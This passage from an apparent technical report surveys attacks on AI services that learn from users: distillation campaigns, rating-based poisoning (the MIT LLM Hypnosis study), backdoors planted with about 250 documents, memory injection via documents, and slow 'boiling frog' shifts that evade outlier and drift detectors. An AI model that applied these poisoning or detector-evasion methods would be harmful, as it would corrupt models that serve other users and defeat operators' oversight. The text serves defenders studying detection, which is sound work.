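| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |

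A few accounts may be much busier than the average, but a per-account query limit would probably still miss most of the accounts in the first three rows unless it also blocked ordinary users. Alibaba's 850 a day would be a lot for a person typing, but not for a company's software.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They warn that the six companies spread their requests over several providers, and that some go-betweens automatically obscure user metadata. No single provider's log would then contain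 the whole campaign, so the agencies advise model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records.

### Disputed claims and missing evidence

The exchange counts and most of the technical detail come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse. In February, Anthropic named the kinds of signal it used but didn't publish the underlying logs. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

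Saying that accounts work together is a weaker claim than saying which company is behind them. OpenAI could be right that thousands of accounts were coordinated but wrong that Moonshot was behind them. An operator who only wants to stop an attack can usually act on the weaker claim.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. This answers the general complaint about distillation better than the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Replies from the accused companies are harder to find. Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, asked Moonshot for comment, but its article doesn't include a reply.

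### What the reported reductions measure

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Reasoning tokens are the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and distillers value them more than the answer.

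A figure like this includes only the extraction that the company recognises or estimates. Suppose known distillers took 100 million tokens a day before the change and 5 million afterwards, a fall of 95%. If distillers now take another 20 million a day through new accounts that nobody has linked, the real fall is 75%. Measured extraction would fall if defences improved, but also if distillers got better at hiding.

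Account linking was also only one of several changes. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese business news report by 许, describes limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The 90% to 99% figure doesn't separate the effect of the bans from that of the other changes. Anthropic gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

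The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1% per request. Outsiders can't infer from this how many innocent accounts Anthropic banned because they were in the wrong group, and a wrongful ban harms a customer much more than one blocked request.

OpenAI's enforcement is on a similar scale. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that in November the company said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) says OpenAI looks for connections in the features of requests and accounts, then penalises whole groups. It adds that OpenAI didn't publish how often it blocks legitimate requests by mistake. OpenAI's headline result, a fall in successful extraction from 54% to 0.2%, comes from internal tests of the model and its safeguards, so it doesn't measure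 account linking.

Some bans may have been mistaken. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, collected complaints about a wave of OpenAI bans in early November. Many of the users had shared accounts or resold access, but some said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the bans, so the causes are speculation. A few days earlier, the company had begun limiting how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, both of which families and small firms can easily share.

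### What carries over to other attacks

Distillation is relatively easy to detect because the attacker needs an enormous number of answers, often on a few subjects, and must collect them over weeks. Membership inference and poisoning attacks can be much smaller.

| Signal | Distillation | Membership inference | Poisoning through ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared card, address or device | Useful | Useful if the attacker has several accounts | Useful, though free accounts have no card |
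| Synchronised timing | Useful | Useful only for attacks with many queries | Weaker, because honest users also react together |
| Near-identical inputs | Useful | Useful only if the attacker sends altered copies | Weak alone, because honest users receive the same messages |
| Unusual total volume | Strong | Weak unless there are many targets or many queries per target | Weak |
| Narrow subject | Strong | Depends on the targets | Strong if the ratings favour one item |

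Linking accounts could be very useful against poisoning through ratings. In the earlier spam example, 334 accounts rescued one advertisement when the operator expected 40, but a wrongly junked newsletter could produce a similar surge. The graph helps distinguish the two cases, because a newsletter's subscribers should mostly be unconnected. If 290 of the 334 accounts form one tight group through shared addresses and devices, a single spammer is a likely explanation. This test needs only a few hundred ratings and works even if each account gives just one.

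Linking accounts has to work quickly, though. Nearly four weeks passed between the first activity OpenAI observed in July and the end of the campaign. A model that updates every five hours would have gone through about 130 updates in that time. Anthropic's fastest bans, at under two hours, would have been in time for most of those updates, but the company already knew that kind of attack well.

Among membership inference attacks, those that need hundreds or thousands of similar queries most resemble distillation. If an attacker splits these queries among accounts, they are all still in the log, and pooling the accounts brings them back together, as in the X-ray example.

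Attacks that send one ordinary query per target are harder to detect, even when they cover many targets. If an attacker tests 5,000 people through 500 accounts, with ten queries from each, payment details might link the accounts. But the queries wouldn't resemble one another, and the group could look like a reseller with 500 small customers.

One weak signal, an exact match with a training record, does become much stronger after pooling. On the earlier assumptions, one in ten of the attacker's targets is in the training data, and one normal query in 1,000 matches a training record. An honest account with ten queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one match, so on a large service a match in a single account is weak evidence of an attack. The linked group would have about 500 matches, while the same number of normal queries would produce about five. This still wouldn't work for a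 model that trains on its own traffic, because honest users would produce too many matches.

Linking accounts can't help when an attacker uses one account to send one query about one person, because there is no second account to link. Sharing evidence between companies is also less useful here than against distillation. A distiller may query several providers' models, but someone interested in one hospital's training data has no reason to query models that weren't trained on it.

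The published cases also don't show how well these methods work against membership inference in practice. Anthropic's September report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, but neither membership inference nor poisoning. Neither the company disclosures nor the US advisory discussed here document a membership inference attack that an operator caught in live traffic. Such attacks may be rare, companies may not look for them, or the attacks may leave too little evidence in the logs. The measured detection rates for membership inference come from experiments in which researchers ran the attacks themselves.

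## How live inputs can poison a model that keeps learning

Poisoning of live services is better documented than membership inference, partly because some attacks happened in public. An attacker can poison a model that learns from its users by sending it content, reporting messages, rating its answers or planting false information in its memory.

### Tay and the spam filters

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to study how software learns to converse. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day of its launch in March 2016, Tay was posting offensive messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

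Lee didn't explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld, but many people believed users told Tay to repeat phrases, which Tay then added to its vocabulary. A bot that repeats an insult on request has only followed an instruction, but it has been poisoned if it later uses the insult with someone who never asked for it. Lee's statement doesn't make clear how many of Tay's offensive posts were of each kind.

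In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. They also showed that a targeted attack could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Attacks like these don't require false labels. If an attacker fills junk mail with everyday words, recipients will correctly report it as junk, and the filter may learn to treat those words as signs of spam.

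Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that model skewing was the most common kind of poisoning seen in practice. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to shift a classifier's boundary between good and bad inputs, as in the campaigns against Gmail's spam classifier described earlier.

### Content used for training

Some models train directly on the text or images that users send. For example, a chatbot service logs the documents that users paste in, removes duplicates and obvious junk, and at the next update trains the model to predict the remaining text. If enough documents contain the same false claim, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

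Each poisoned document looks like an ordinary upload in the log. A reviewer can't tell a false statement about a small company from a true one without checking the facts, and a backdoor trigger may look like a product code or a typo. An analyst has a better chance of detecting the attack by comparing uploads, for example by finding the same unusual phrase in 200 documents from 60 accounts.

Checking labels doesn't catch every poisoning attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change labels from clean-label attacks, which alter the input but leave its label correct, so a reviewer who compares an altered picture with its label finds no mistake. Large neural networks can also memorise a few poisoned examples and still perform well on everything else.

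In the fastest version of this route, the model learns from each message before the next one arrives. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a hostile user's messages on four open models in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*. The models complied with harmful requests an average of 13 percentage points more often than when they received the same messages without learning. Screening the incoming messages flagged every attack sequence, but a detector that measured how predictable the text was to the model missed every successful attack on the one model where it was tested. At the end of each session, the service in this experiment discarded what the model had learned, so the attacker couldn't affect other users.

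### Labels and reports

Each time one of the spammer's accounts in the earlier example marked an advertisement as "not junk", the log entry contained a real account, a real message and a believable opinion, since people disagree about which advertisements they want. The marks were suspicious only because there were 334 of them.

Software can send reports too. The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked for other users. An attacker sends false reports that a secure library failed and a malicious one worked, and the agent starts to recommend the malicious library. A single false report of failure looks like a real one, because software fails for many reasons other than an attack.

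Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the reports that users' machines sent with those that the operator received. This would reveal reports altered in transit, but not false reports sent from a machine that the attacker owns. Their more useful suggestion here is to check whether one customer is responsible for most of the bad results, such as 90% of the failures recorded for a library. An attacker could evade this check by spreading the reports over many accounts, so the operator would also need to link accounts.

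### Ratings of answers

Ratings are harder to check than labels because they record a preference. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel agent model learns which airlines and booking sites users like. An attacker's automated accounts give five stars whenever the model picks an expensive scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one. An analyst who reads a single five-star rating from these accounts would think it came from a satisfied customer.

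Zhang and colleagues list several signs of an attack that can appear across many ratings. One region or range of network addresses might suddenly send five times its usual number of five-star ratings for one provider. Ratings might arrive at fixed intervals, as if a script had sent them. If unsafe answers consistently receive better ratings than safe ones, someone may be training the model to drop its safeguards. These signs are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often they would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

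### The MIT study of ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, MIT, 2025, revised 2026) tested how much damage a user could do with ratings alone. The attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and approve or disapprove of the answers, but can't write the answers or add anything else to the training data.

The attacker therefore needs the model to make the false statement itself. The study used prompts that sometimes produced the statement, followed by approval when it appeared and disapproval when it didn't. The statement appeared in 43% of trials with GPT-5 and, among open models, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B.

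Hillel and colleagues then simulated an update by training Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which (10%) were poisoned. Their main tests made the model choose between a true statement and a false one, or between secure and insecure code. They also asked open questions, as a real user would. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| What the attacker taught | Attacker's access | Choice of two answers | Open questions |
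|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | Direct access to training data | 97% | 93% |
| An invented animal is real | Prompts and ratings | 51% to 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. The rate for the animal statement rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that other users would later ask.

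The model scored 63.2% on a general knowledge test before any poisoning, 62.9% after the attack with direct access and about 60% after the attack through ratings. These drops are small enough that an operator who checked only this score would probably approve the update for release.

The smallest number of poisoned examples that had a statistically significant effect was 100, in the financial news test. Even when the researchers mixed these with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The invented spam filter log described earlier had 41,870 pieces of feedback in one night. If the result held there, an attacker would need to supply only 100 of them, or about 0.24%.

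The results on open questions are much less alarming, except for code. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time, and no ordinary user could supply half the ratings on a large service.

Code was probably easier to poison because the model already knew how to write both the secure and insecure versions. The insecure version only switched off a check of a website's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does than to teach it a new fact. Operators of coding assistants therefore have more reason to worry about this attack than operators of general chatbots.

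The training method also seems to matter. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was 11% on the two-answer questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this effect comparable to KTO's, but it looks much weaker than the 51% to 65% reported with KTO.

The researchers built the training data themselves and didn't attack a live service. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. One such safeguard could be to search the logs for approved answers that repeat a claim from the prompt, because the false statement first appears in the attacker's prompt. Honest users also approve such answers, for instance after asking for a translation, but several hundred approvals of one unusual claim would be worth investigating.

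### Stored memories and documents

An attacker can change a system's later answers without retraining the model if the system saves notes or looks up documents. Suppose a customer service agent keeps a shared file of lessons from earlier conversations. A customer claims that the company refunds late deliveries without a receipt, and the agent saves this as a lesson and uses it to approve the next customer's refund. The change takes effect as soon as the agent saves the lesson.

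The saved note looks legitimate because an honest customer could have said the same thing, and it may even be true. The log of the later conversation also looks normal, because the agent consulted its memory and followed what it found. Zhang and colleagues describe a more dangerous case in which a false record enters a medical agent's memory and the agent later recommends the wrong dose to a doctor.

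If each customer has a separate memory, an attacker who lies to the agent mostly harms their own account. But the attacker can still add to another customer's memory by hiding an instruction in a document or web page that the customer asks the agent to read. The log then records the new memory under the victim's account, so an analyst who looks only at accounts would investigate the wrong person.

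Zhang and colleagues recommend logging every change to the memory, with its author and a hash of its content, and attaching to each answer the identifiers of the memories the system used. If several bad answers share one memory, the analyst can find the conversation that created it. The log should also record where each document came from, how far the operator trusts that source, and what changed each time the system updated its index. A document that keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions is also suspicious, though it might just be a popular help page.

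### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Earlier research on poisoning a language model's initial training assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

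The backdoor worked with 250 documents at every model size but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

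They didn't test live updates, but a periodic update is a form of fine-tuning, so the finding probably carries over in part. Hillel and colleagues' results support this, because the success of their attack through ratings also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. If that is true of live services in general, millions of honest users are weaker protection than they seem.

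The figure of 250 documents isn't a reliable threshold for live systems. Souly and colleagues put complete poisoned documents in the training data, while an attacker on a live service doesn't know which inputs the operator will keep. An attacker who can only rate answers also doesn't write the text that the model learns from. The number may also depend on the behaviour the attacker wants, since making a model write gibberish after a trigger could be easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task.

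A live model also continues to train on clean data after the attack. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release.

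### Poisoning one task in a sequence

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to reduce a model's overall accuracy. The image classifiers in the study learned a series of tasks, each with new image categories, and kept no examples from earlier tasks. The attacker could alter the data for one task but couldn't see the model or the data for any other task.

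The attack used standard image distortions, such as blur, and left the labels correct. In one experiment, a classifier learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 two at a time, and the attacker distorted the images in one category of the third pair. The table compares this classifier's final accuracy with that of one that learned all ten categories at once.

| Training | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
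|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, clean data | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| In sequence, one category distorted | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| All at once, clean data | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All at once, one category distorted | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the classifier learned all the tasks at once. When it learned them in sequence, accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points on earlier tasks, whose data the attacker had never touched, and by 13.7 points on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues think the classifier learned to tell the two categories apart by the distortion instead of by what the pictures showed, and that this interfered with later learning.

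The size of the effect depended on the learning method. The figures above are for Learning without Forgetting. With another method, EWC, the same attack reduced overall accuracy only from 18.2% to 14.8%, though that classifier was already performing badly before the attack.

An operator might not notice the attack at the time. Developers often hold out part of the new data to test the model, but if an attacker supplied the data, the held-out part contains the same distortions. The poisoned classifiers scored reasonably well on this held-out data and much worse on clean pictures. If the operator has kept clean examples from earlier tasks, testing the updated model on them could reveal the damage.

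This attack needs far more data than a backdoor does. On CIFAR-100, distorting every picture in half of a task's categories worked well, but distorting only 80% of the pictures in those categories was much less effective. One user among thousands could rarely control that much of an update, but a single supplier could if, for example, a hospital network added a clinic and trained the next update entirely on that clinic's scans.

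Mixing old examples into each update largely counters the attack, because training then resembles learning everything at once. This assumes the old examples are clean. If an earlier attack went unnoticed, the operator would retrain on the poisoned data with every update.

### Which products learn from their users

Cursor has disclosed the clearest update schedule, a cycle of about five hours for its Composer model. Hillel and colleagues say that language model providers often collect ratings from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically update their models with them. They cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, or excessively flattering, but don't give any company's update schedule. An outsider therefore can't tell how soon a false rating might affect such a model, or whether the company would use it at all.

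### What repeated updates change

An attacker who poisons a model before its release usually gets one attempt. If the model keeps learning, they can try again with every update. Suppose each attempt has a probability $q$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 2%, an attacker who tries every night for a week has about a 13% chance of success. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 attempts in the same week, which raises the chance to about 50%.

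An attacker can learn from each attempt, so real attempts aren't independent. After an update, they can ask the model about their target to see whether the answer has changed. If it hasn't, they can change the wording or send more examples. These checks leave a trace of the same account, or a linked one, returning to the same subject after each update, though honest users do this too.

Forgetting can help either side. Pawlak and colleagues' attack makes a model forget more of what it had learned correctly, but a model can also forget poison. As a simple illustration, suppose an attacker adds $b$ poisoned examples to each update and a fraction $r$ of their effect survives each later update. After $n$ updates, the combined effect equals that of

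$$b\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

fresh examples. With 25 examples a night and 95% of the effect surviving, the total passes 250 after 14 nights. If only 90% survives, the total approaches 250 but never gets there. Nobody has measured $r$ for a commercial service, and it probably varies with the behaviour and the training method.

A slow campaign like this also makes each batch look cleaner. An operator who examines updates one at a time would see 25 unusual records among tens of thousands each night for two weeks. Finding the campaign may require searching across several updates, which is possible only if the logs and lineage records go back that far.

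Fast updates leave little time for people to examine the data. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take 50,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. To finish within Composer's five-hour cycle, Cursor would need 10,000 reviewers for every billion tokens it collected.

Reviewers could read a random sample instead, but they would probably miss a small attack. If 250 of a million records are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of containing any of them. Even then, the reviewer might not recognise a poisoned record, because a single one can look ordinary. For updates this large and frequent, software has to do most of the screening by looking for statistical patterns across many records.

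## Telling poisoning from ordinary change in the data

An operator can screen live data before a model learns from it, by judging each record separately or by comparing batches with earlier ones. Most screening methods assume that poisoned data is rare and looks different from honest data. The second assumption can fail if a careful attacker imitates honest data, or if users change their habits and honest data starts to look unusual.

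### Filtering out unusual records

An outlier filter rejects records that look unlike the rest. A simple version turns each record into a feature vector $x$, keeps the mean $c$ of the records it has accepted, and rejects a new record if

$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r$$

The operator chooses the radius $r$ using past data, for example so that the filter rejects one honest record in 1,000.

A filter that rejects messages far from the mean should catch crude poison, such as a junk message padded with thousands of dictionary words. It won't catch a false label on an ordinary message, because the message itself is close to the mean. The filter could also check whether each label agrees with the labels on similar messages, but it would then reject labels from honest users who disagree with the majority.

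Outlier filters can also exclude minorities. If 0.5% of a chatbot's users write in Welsh and the filter discards the 1% of records furthest from the mean, it could discard everything those users write. The model would then never learn from them, and their messages would look just as unusual at the next update.

Genuine changes in the data can also look like poisoning. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) note that models needed daily updates during the Covid-19 pandemic, when any new confirmed data was extremely valuable. A poisoning filter built on 2019 data might well have rejected it.

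### Comparing two windows

A two-window test ignores individual records and asks whether recent data as a whole differs from a reference window. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For some feature of the data, let $F(x)$ be the share of records with a value of $x$ or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

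Suppose a spam filter's operator compares the number of links in two windows of 1,000 messages each (the figures are invented).

| Links in the message | Reference window | Recent window | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| 2 or fewer | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 5 or fewer | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

The largest gap is 9 points, so $D = 0.09$. With two windows of $N$ records, chance alone produces a gap above about $1.36\sqrt{2/N}$ only 5% of the time. For 1,000 records that threshold is 0.061, so the messages have probably changed. The operator can't tell from this test whether a spammer or the start of the Christmas sales caused the change.

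It also misses small attacks. If poisoned records make up a share $\nu$ of the recent window, they can change $F(x)$ by at most $\nu$ at any point, whatever values they contain. The invented spam filter log described earlier had 41,870 feedback items in one night. If 250 of them were poisoned, they could add at most 0.006 to the gap, which is below the threshold of 0.009 for windows of that size.

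A larger window makes this worse because the threshold shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the share made up by a fixed number of poisoned records shrinks faster, as $1/N$. Once the windows exceed about 17,000 records, 250 poisoned ones can't reach the threshold unless random variation adds to their effect. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, though during a model's initial training rather than through a live service.

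The operator could test many features in case the poison stands out more clearly in one of them. But 200 tests a night, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about ten false alarms.

### Drift detectors

A drift detector continuously monitors the data and signals when the model needs to adapt. Many detectors track the model's mistakes. EDDM, for example, counts the records between one mistake and the next, and treats a falling count as a sign of drift. ADWIN compares an older window of data with a newer one and signals drift when their means differ by more than a threshold.

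Korycki and Krawczyk describe two levels of alarm. After a warning, the system starts saving recent records and trains a replacement model on them. If the detector then confirms drift, the replacement takes over. This is useful when the old data is out of date, but it gives an attacker who can trigger both alarms much more influence. If the system has saved 1,000 records, 250 poisoned ones make up a quarter of the replacement's training data, compared with 0.025% of a dataset of a million.

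Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams of at least a million records each. They first flipped the labels on 5% to 25% of the records. Performance was acceptable at 5% and 10%, but at higher rates the detectors began to fail, and in many cases the models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

The second attack inserted false concepts, meaning groups of records with a consistent but wrong pattern. Unlike scattered errors, which look like noise, a consistent pattern looks like something new that the model should learn. The heaviest attack used 100 groups of 250 records each. Those 25,000 records were 2.5% of the shortest stream, yet models relying on any of the five detectors ended up doing worse than random guessing.

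Korycki and Krawczyk also built a more robust detector. A small neural network learns to reconstruct normal records, and a rising reconstruction error suggests drift. During training, the network limits the influence of extreme records and ignores features that look corrupted. The detector performed much better than the standard ones under both attacks. However, the poison consisted of random label changes and computer-generated patterns, so the tests didn't include an attacker who had studied the detector. The design still relies on poison being a small part of the data.

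Later work suggests that a drift alarm is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran the drift detector EDDM while poisoning models that monitor networks of connected devices. Only a small share of EDDM's alarms coincided with the poisoning, and when the attack flipped labels, there was no clear overlap.

A team that wants its model to keep up with changing data may use a drift detector to choose unusual records for training, whereas an outlier filter would discard them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies malware classifiers that retrain on the samples that have drifted furthest. Human analysts check each sample, so the attacker can't use false labels. Instead, the attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a hidden trigger, and later adds the same trigger to malware.

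To succeed, the malware has to fool the classifier and stay out of the 500 most drifted samples, which the analysts inspect. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack as a whole less successful. CADE, one of the drift detectors, maps similar programs close together. As the number of poisoned programs grew, there was less room to keep them distinct near the centre of the harmless group, so CADE placed programs with the trigger further out, where they looked more suspicious.

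This was clearest when the detector used a small neural network, and it didn't happen in every test. It is also hard to tell from the experiments how much the poison helped against the classifier. With the strongest trigger on Windows malware, 96% to 100% of samples already fooled an unpoisoned classifier. After training on 1,000 poisoned programs, the figure was 91% to 100%. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every newly added training sample came from the attacker, which is unlikely on a busy service.

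### How a slow attacker moves the baseline

An outlier filter has to update its mean because honest data changes, so an attacker can move the mean far enough for the filter to accept a record it would originally have rejected. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how quickly an attacker could do this.

Suppose the mean starts with $n$ honest records, and an attacker who knows its position sends every later record. The attacker does best by placing each record exactly $r$ from the current mean, toward the target. The filter accepts that record, and no other acceptable record would move the mean further toward the target.

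If the filter remembers everything, the first poisoned record is one of $n+1$ and moves the mean by $r/(n+1)$. The next moves it by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ poisoned records, the total shift is

$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \approx r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

A filter can instead forget gradually by always giving the newest record a weight of $1/n$. Every poisoned record then moves the mean by $r/n$, so the total shift is

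$$r\,\frac{i}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of $2r$ takes $1{,}000(e^2-1)$, or about 6,400, poisoned records if the filter keeps every record, but only 2,000 if it gradually discounts old ones. The average rate of shift is the same if the filter instead uses a window and drops a random record each time it adds a new one.

Dropping the oldest record makes the attack even easier because, for the first 1,000 steps, each poisoned record replaces a clean one that helped keep the mean where it was. In the table, the average of those clean records is assumed to equal the original mean.

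| Shift in the mean | Remembers everything | Forgets gradually | Drops the oldest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | About 1,700 | 1,000 | About 690 |
| $2r$ | About 6,400 | 2,000 | About 1,160 |
| $5r$ | About 147,000 | 5,000 | About 2,670 |

Forgetting old records helps the filter keep up with honest users, but it also helps an attacker shift the filter. A filter that remembers everything looks much safer but adapts far more slowly. Suppose users' messages change permanently and their new centre is $0.5r$ from the old one. A 1,000-record window that drops its oldest record catches up completely after 1,000 new messages. A mean that started with 1,000 records and never forgets has covered only half the distance by then, and needs 9,000 messages in total to cover 90% of it. If it started with a million records, covering 90% takes 9 million messages.

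The filter can reject a sudden, legitimate change in the data but accept a slow attack. If the new legitimate messages are all more than $r$ from the old mean, the filter rejects them all and never adapts. The attacker avoids rejection by changing their messages in small steps, which honest users have no reason to do.

### Slow poisoning in practice

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this kind of attack on a detector for Abilene, a US research network. The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It learned the main patterns in a week of traffic and flagged large departures from them.

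The attacker first added junk traffic to the route they planned to use, so that the detector, once trained on it, would treat large swings there as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Increasing the traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% for one week doubled that rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%. In a slower version, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% per week over three weeks and had a 50% chance of evading detection.

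The slow attack works because the detector retrains every week. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues explain that before retraining, the detector removes any data it has flagged. Each week's model therefore filters the next model's training data, and a small enough increase gets through every time. The paper calls this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice slowly heating water.

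Their defence replaced variance, which a few extreme values can change greatly, with a measure based on medians. If an attacker adds 50 huge values to 950 honest ones, the mean can shift a lot, but the median moves only 25 places along the sorted list. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed about as well as the original when there was no poisoning. The method still relies on most of the data being honest. It also protects only the detector's model of normal traffic, which is easier than protecting everything a language model might learn.

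There is little evidence about slow attacks on newer models. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues listed gradual poisoning over many learning cycles as a topic for future research.

### Keeping a frozen reference

The most direct defence against a moving baseline is a trusted reference set that never changes. People check its records, and live data can't enter it. If an attacker moves the mean by $0.1r$ a week, a comparison with the previous week shows only that small shift, but after ten weeks a comparison with the reference set shows a shift of $r$.

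But ordinary changes also accumulate. A reference set from January contains no parcel notices from a delivery company that opened in June, so the screen will flag those notices until someone updates the set. Each update gives the attacker another chance to poison it. An operator can keep the older sets and compare new data with several of them, which at least shows when a change began.

Checking records by hand also limits the size of the trusted set. With 1,000 trusted records, the threshold in the two-window test can't fall below about 0.043, however much live data the operator collects. Halving that minimum would take four times as many trusted records. Even with an unlimited trusted set, 250 poisoned records in a batch of 41,870 wouldn't reach the threshold, because chance variation in the batch itself is too large.

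A fixed baseline can miss slow changes as well. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained simulated robots to walk and then gradually corrupted their velocity readings. The detectors compared each robot's prediction errors with those from a clean period at the start. They almost never detected corruption that grew more slowly than a certain rate, but nearly always detected it just above that rate. None detected readings that drifted up and down in a regular cycle, at any strength tested.

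No attacker took part in these experiments, and the corruption affected the robots' sensor readings, not their training data. Each test ended 700 steps after the corruption began, so the detectors might have caught some of the slower changes in a longer test. One result is still a warning for operators of fast-learning models. At some levels of corruption, a one-legged robot fell after about 25 steps, before the detectors had the roughly 50 steps of data they needed to respond.

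### Limiting how much one attacker can contribute

The earlier calculation assumed that the attacker sends every record. On a real service, honest records keep arriving and pull the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the data and the mean has moved by $D$ times the radius. A poisoned record pushes it $r/n$ further away, while an honest one pulls it back by $Dr/n$ on average. These forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the average shift never exceeds

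$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

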